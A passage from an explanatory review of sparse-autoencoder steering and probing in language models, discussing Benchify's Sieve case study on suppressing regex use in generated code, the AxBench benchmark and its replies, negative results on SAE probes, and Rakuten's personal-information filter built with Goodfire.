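Python's string methods need no import and work directly on the value that the test already has, so a model can switch to them quite late. That may have helped the conditional edits in Sieve. A rule against recursion would be a harder test, since a function that avoids recursion often needs a different structure from its first line. Success with regexes is therefore weak evidence that an edit triggered by a feature can replace one plan with another.

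### Rewinding

Arthur Conmy, one of the Gemma Scope researchers, proposed a method between rejection and steering. A program would check the output about every 100 tokens. If it found a regex in the latest tokens, it would go back about 100 tokens, insert a comment such as `# Don't use regex here` where the code allowed one, and let the model continue.

Pai considered this a reasonable baseline but objected that resampling takes a lot of compute and that such a comment is hard to insert usefully. Pai also pointed out that repeating the instructions had failed, and saw no principled reason why a reminder just before generation should work much worse than one in the middle of the code.

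Conmy's comment could plausibly be more effective, though, because it would sit within 100 tokens of the regex, away from the prompt's competing instructions, and would appear only after the model had gone wrong. This is easy to test, but the team's experiment with repetition did not test it.

The extra computation also looks manageable. For a 400-token test with a 10% chance of a regex, full retries add about 44 tokens per accepted test on average. Rewinding adds about 10 if the comment works the first time, or 20 if it works half the time. A participant pointed out that rewinding should take little extra computation if the software keeps its stored results for the tokens before the rewind. A bigger worry is that the model may commit to a regex early, since going back 100 tokens from the end of a 400-token test leaves `import re` at the top. The program might have to rewind to the import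 itself, which would be little more than rejection sampling with a hint.

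## What became of it as a practical tool

Marks called Sieve "a big milestone for the field of interpretability" but found it hard to draw a general lesson from it. The model may have written regexes because its prompt held more instructions than it could follow. Marks guessed that a larger model would follow them all, so nobody would need to edit its internals. Marks suggested that resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) might be a more lasting use, because a jailbroken model is also failing to follow detailed instructions.

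*AxBench* offers some support for the guess. It measured how well different methods get a model to work a given concept into its answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average score for prompting rose from 0.71 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 1.07 with the 9-billion-parameter one, while SAE steering stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17. But each prompt asked for only one concept, so the increase is weak evidence about prompts as crowded as Benchify's.

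Instructions can still fail in an 8-billion-parameter model when the text is long. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make two reasoning models use a particular strategy, such as backtracking, partway through a problem. On competition mathematics, where the reasoning ran to about 15,000 tokens, an instruction inserted into the reasoning worked in 43% of cases, a steering vector in 62% and an SAE feature in 76%. Sieve reported the same ranking. However, models learn to follow instructions from users, and they may follow one inserted into their own reasoning less reliably.

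### Deployment and speed

Benchify had not put Sieve into production when the forum discussed it. The team said it had left Sieve as a case study because Benchify was prioritising parts of its software unrelated to machine learning. Marks had wanted to see whether Benchify would deploy Sieve or discover an unnoticed fault in SAE steering. Without a deployment, that question stayed open. Benchify later moved on to repairing code.

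One participant objected that the demonstration was probably too slow for a commercial service. It ran on Hugging Face Transformers, a library that makes it easy to attach hooks, whereas production services tend to use faster software such as vLLM. The team replied that it had chosen Transformers for simplicity.

The edit itself need not be slow. Fang and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 science questions and found that SAE steering increased the total time by 8.5%, from 329 to 357 seconds. But rejection sampling adds only slightly more work when the model seldom breaks the rule. If one test in ten contains a regex, retries add about 11% to the work, so steering with this overhead would save almost no time even if it removed every regex. If three tests in ten contain one, retries add 43%, and steering could be much faster.

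Another participant suggested building the edit into the model as an extra, mostly empty layer, so that fast software could run it without special code. The layer's attention part would add nothing. A single neuron in the rest of the layer would use the feature's encoder row $w_f$ as its input weights and the reversed decoder direction as its output weights:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_f\cdot h + b_f)\,d_f$$

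The neuron outputs zero wherever the feature's score is negative, so the edit is conditional without extra programming. Adding one layer to Llama's 32 would make generation take only about 3% longer, though the participant called the idea horribly inefficient. The result would be an approximation, because Llama's neurons use a different function from ReLU and the model rescales each vector before it reaches them.

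### *AxBench* and the replies to it

*AxBench* appeared soon after Sieve and cited it as a success in an otherwise mixed record for SAE steering. The benchmark covers 500 concepts, which it took from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. For each concept, the model answers ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. Half of the instructions serve to choose the strength and the other half to score it. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

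$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept gets zero. The table gives average scores for the larger Gemma model at two layers. The last two rows come from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, a reply by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025).

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
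| Steering vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SAE feature, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In *AxBench*, SAE features steered better than probes but worse than steering vectors, whereas Sieve reported that they beat both. The training data may explain the difference. *AxBench* had a language model write 144 labelled examples for each concept, and if Marks was right that poor data hurt Sieve's baselines, cleaner data should help the steering vector. *AxBench* also applied its edits at every token, so its result is relevant to Sieve's constant SAE edit but doesn't test the conditional ones.

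Using labels to choose SAE features made the features much better at detecting a concept but did not improve steering. The chance that a feature ranked a text with the concept above one without it rose from about 70% to 92%, while the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

Arad and colleagues explain this by distinguishing features that respond to the input from features that change the output. One early-layer feature in Gemma activates on the word "primary". Turning it up has little effect until the model starts repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". A later feature for "hair" detects the word poorly, but turning it up makes the model write coherent sentences about hair.

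To find useful features, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. They then run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up, and look at the best-ranked token from the list. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the output score is roughly

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p .$$

Keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 gave the figures in the last row of the table, which are close to LoRA at layer 20. Part of the improvement came from the rerun itself, which beat the scores in *AxBench* even without the filter and accounts for most of the gain at layer 31. The filter also makes the task easier, because each concept in the benchmark comes from one feature, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the test. Benchify needed to steer regexes and couldn't have switched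 to an easier concept.

Features in the first half of Gemma had output scores near zero. Tilde Research's SAEs for Llama are at layers 8, 10 and 12 of 32, which looks like a poor choice by this measure. However, the score mainly measures a feature's direct effect on particular tokens, and an edit at layer 10 can also affect the output through the 20 or so layers after it. In *AxBench*, SAE steering scored higher at the earlier of the two layers in both models. Neither result comes from Llama, so the best layer for Sieve remains uncertain.

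Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with ones based on the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature receives the label "baseball" if it is active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. After discarding rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each site. For several sites, the resulting features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

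Skipping the output-score filter made little difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better labels. Prompting scores rose too, possibly because the new labels were simpler and easier for the model to understand. Keeping the best 50 matches favours concepts that SAEs capture well, as the filter in the earlier reply did. Regexes may well be one of them, since they have a distinctive notation and a small set of function names.

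Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless consider feature steering less useful in production because it is "an exercise in *controlled damage*". They edited every token; a conditional edit would damage fewer, but it would require a reliable detector.

### SAE features as detectors

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAE probes, detectors that use a small set of SAE features as inputs, on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary probing methods. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the method picked did better on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was picked on 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

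The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data were poor. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer, corrupted up to half the labels, and used test data unlike the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described their results as "substantially more negative" than before and reported that newer SAE designs, despite better reconstruction, had not improved probing in hard conditions.

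The result with little data matters for Sieve because Sieve's advantage supposedly came from the difficulty of collecting good examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists Sieve among a few promising studies that each examine a single case, with baselines of varying rigour. However, the paper's probes mostly classified a whole text from its last token, while Sieve's edit has to detect when the model is about to write a regex.

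Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They trained probes to recognise requests with harmful intent and tested them on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the team fine-tuned the SAE on chat data. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap, but the combinations lost accuracy on the unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to do best.

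The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting details, such as closing brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. Correcting this may have contributed to the linear probe's good results. Still, the team lowered the priority of SAE research. It thought the few successes, including Sieve, came mostly from "somewhat niche or contrived settings", and it described "is a regex" as a fairly simple concept that SAEs probably capture easily. The problem Sieve addressed arose in practice, so "contrived" does not describe it, though "niche" seems fair.

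In the discussion of that post, Marks accepted many of the negative results but thought they should often lower expectations for interpretability as a whole, not only for SAEs. In Marks's view, when a simple baseline matches an SAE, the task is less impressive than it looked, and tasks on which interpretability has an advantage are rarer than they seemed. Rejection sampling would be such a baseline for Sieve if it worked as well as Karvonen expected.

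Marks still expected interpretability to be most valuable where good labels are hard to get. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

Marks also argued that choosing features automatically is a poor test of what SAEs offer. A fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which to use or exclude. Sieve is closer to this, since the team chose a feature whose meaning it understood.

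### Steering away from something

*AxBench* and its replies tested how well a method adds a concept, while Sieve had to suppress one, which may be harder. Goodfire reported in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that turning up one feature was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required turning down several. Its SAE contained "echo" features that were active on similar text. Goodfire also suspected that later layers restored some of what an edit had removed.

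At every token of a model's reasoning, Fang and colleagues subtracted a feature for checking an answer by a second method. Such checks fell from about 13 per problem to 9, a reduction of about 30%, and accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. The competition has 30 problems, so the drop in accuracy is one problem and may be chance. The reduction in checks is the more useful result. A similar reduction in regexes would leave Benchify with seven bad tests in a hundred instead of ten.

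Conditional edits have suppressed dangerous knowledge much more thoroughly. Khoriaty and colleagues clamped the features that matched dangerous biology, and also tried using them only as a trigger. When any of ten features was active, their code set a separate feature, which Neuronpedia associated with refusal, to a large negative value. Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell to 27.2%, slightly lower than with clamping, but accuracy on the general questions also fell further, to 53.5%.

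The researchers compared this with RMU, a training method that scrambles a model's internal states on dangerous text. After RMU, the model answered 31.5% of the dangerous questions correctly and lost no accuracy on the general ones. The SAE method scored slightly higher on a combined measure they designed, 0.82 to 0.81, because it removed more of the dangerous knowledge. Each figure comes from the best setting tested, so the difference is too small to favour either method. A company that cares mainly about preserving the model's other abilities would choose RMU.

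The closest comparison for steering code is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025). Tahimic and Cheng looked for features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that differed between Python problems it solved and ones it failed. Adding one feature's direction fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At those rates, steering increases the number of correct programs only if the model fails more than 78% of the problems without steering.

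Sieve proposes steering only when another feature predicts an error. That feature caught 98.5% of the wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong, but it ranked a wrong program above a correct one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It probably flags most of the correct programs too, so steering only when it flags a program would protect few of the correct ones from being steered.

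Correctness depends on everything in a program, so it is much harder for a feature to capture than regex use. But the study shows how much damage a constant edit can do to code in one of the model families that Sieve used. It also found that the features for predicting errors and correcting code still worked after instruction tuning, although the SAEs were trained on the base model. That supports Sieve's use of Gemma Scope on an instruction-tuned Gemma.

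### Rakuten and Goodfire

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, has used SAE features in production. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the main model and processes each message. An SAE turns the copy's activations into features, and a classifier uses those features to detect which tokens are personal information.

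Rakuten did not want to train on its customers' personal data, so the classifier learned from synthetic messages. On real messages, the SAE probes found more of the personal information than probes that used the raw activations. On synthetic messages in English alone, the raw-activation probes did as well or better. A much smaller fine-tuned model matched the SAE probes at finding exactly where each item began and ended, and beat them when partial matches counted.

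This result goes against the negative studies of SAE probes, and Goodfire cites Sieve as an earlier exception. The results may differ because the gap between synthetic and real messages was larger than the shifts in those studies. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in the result, but it also reports where the other methods did better.

Rakuten's system never changes what a model writes, so a false alarm may remove a harmless word from a message but can't corrupt a program halfway through. Its classifier also combines many features and learns from a large set of labelled examples, whereas Sieve relied on a hand-picked feature. The deployment is therefore evidence that SAE features can be used to decide when to intervene, but it doesn't test whether steering with a decoder direction is a good way to intervene.

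Goodfire had also offered steering itself, through a 2024 interface that let users turn features of Llama 3 8B up and down. That November, Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argued that steering can take over when developers have spent hours on a prompt and every change causes a new fault. This argument closely fits Benchify's case. The product also supported conditional steering, so a customer service agent might offer a bigger discount when the customer was angry.

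In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the interface and the accompanying service for developers. It gave no reason. Demand may have been low, or the company may have wanted its staff for other work. It continued to publish interpretability research that year.
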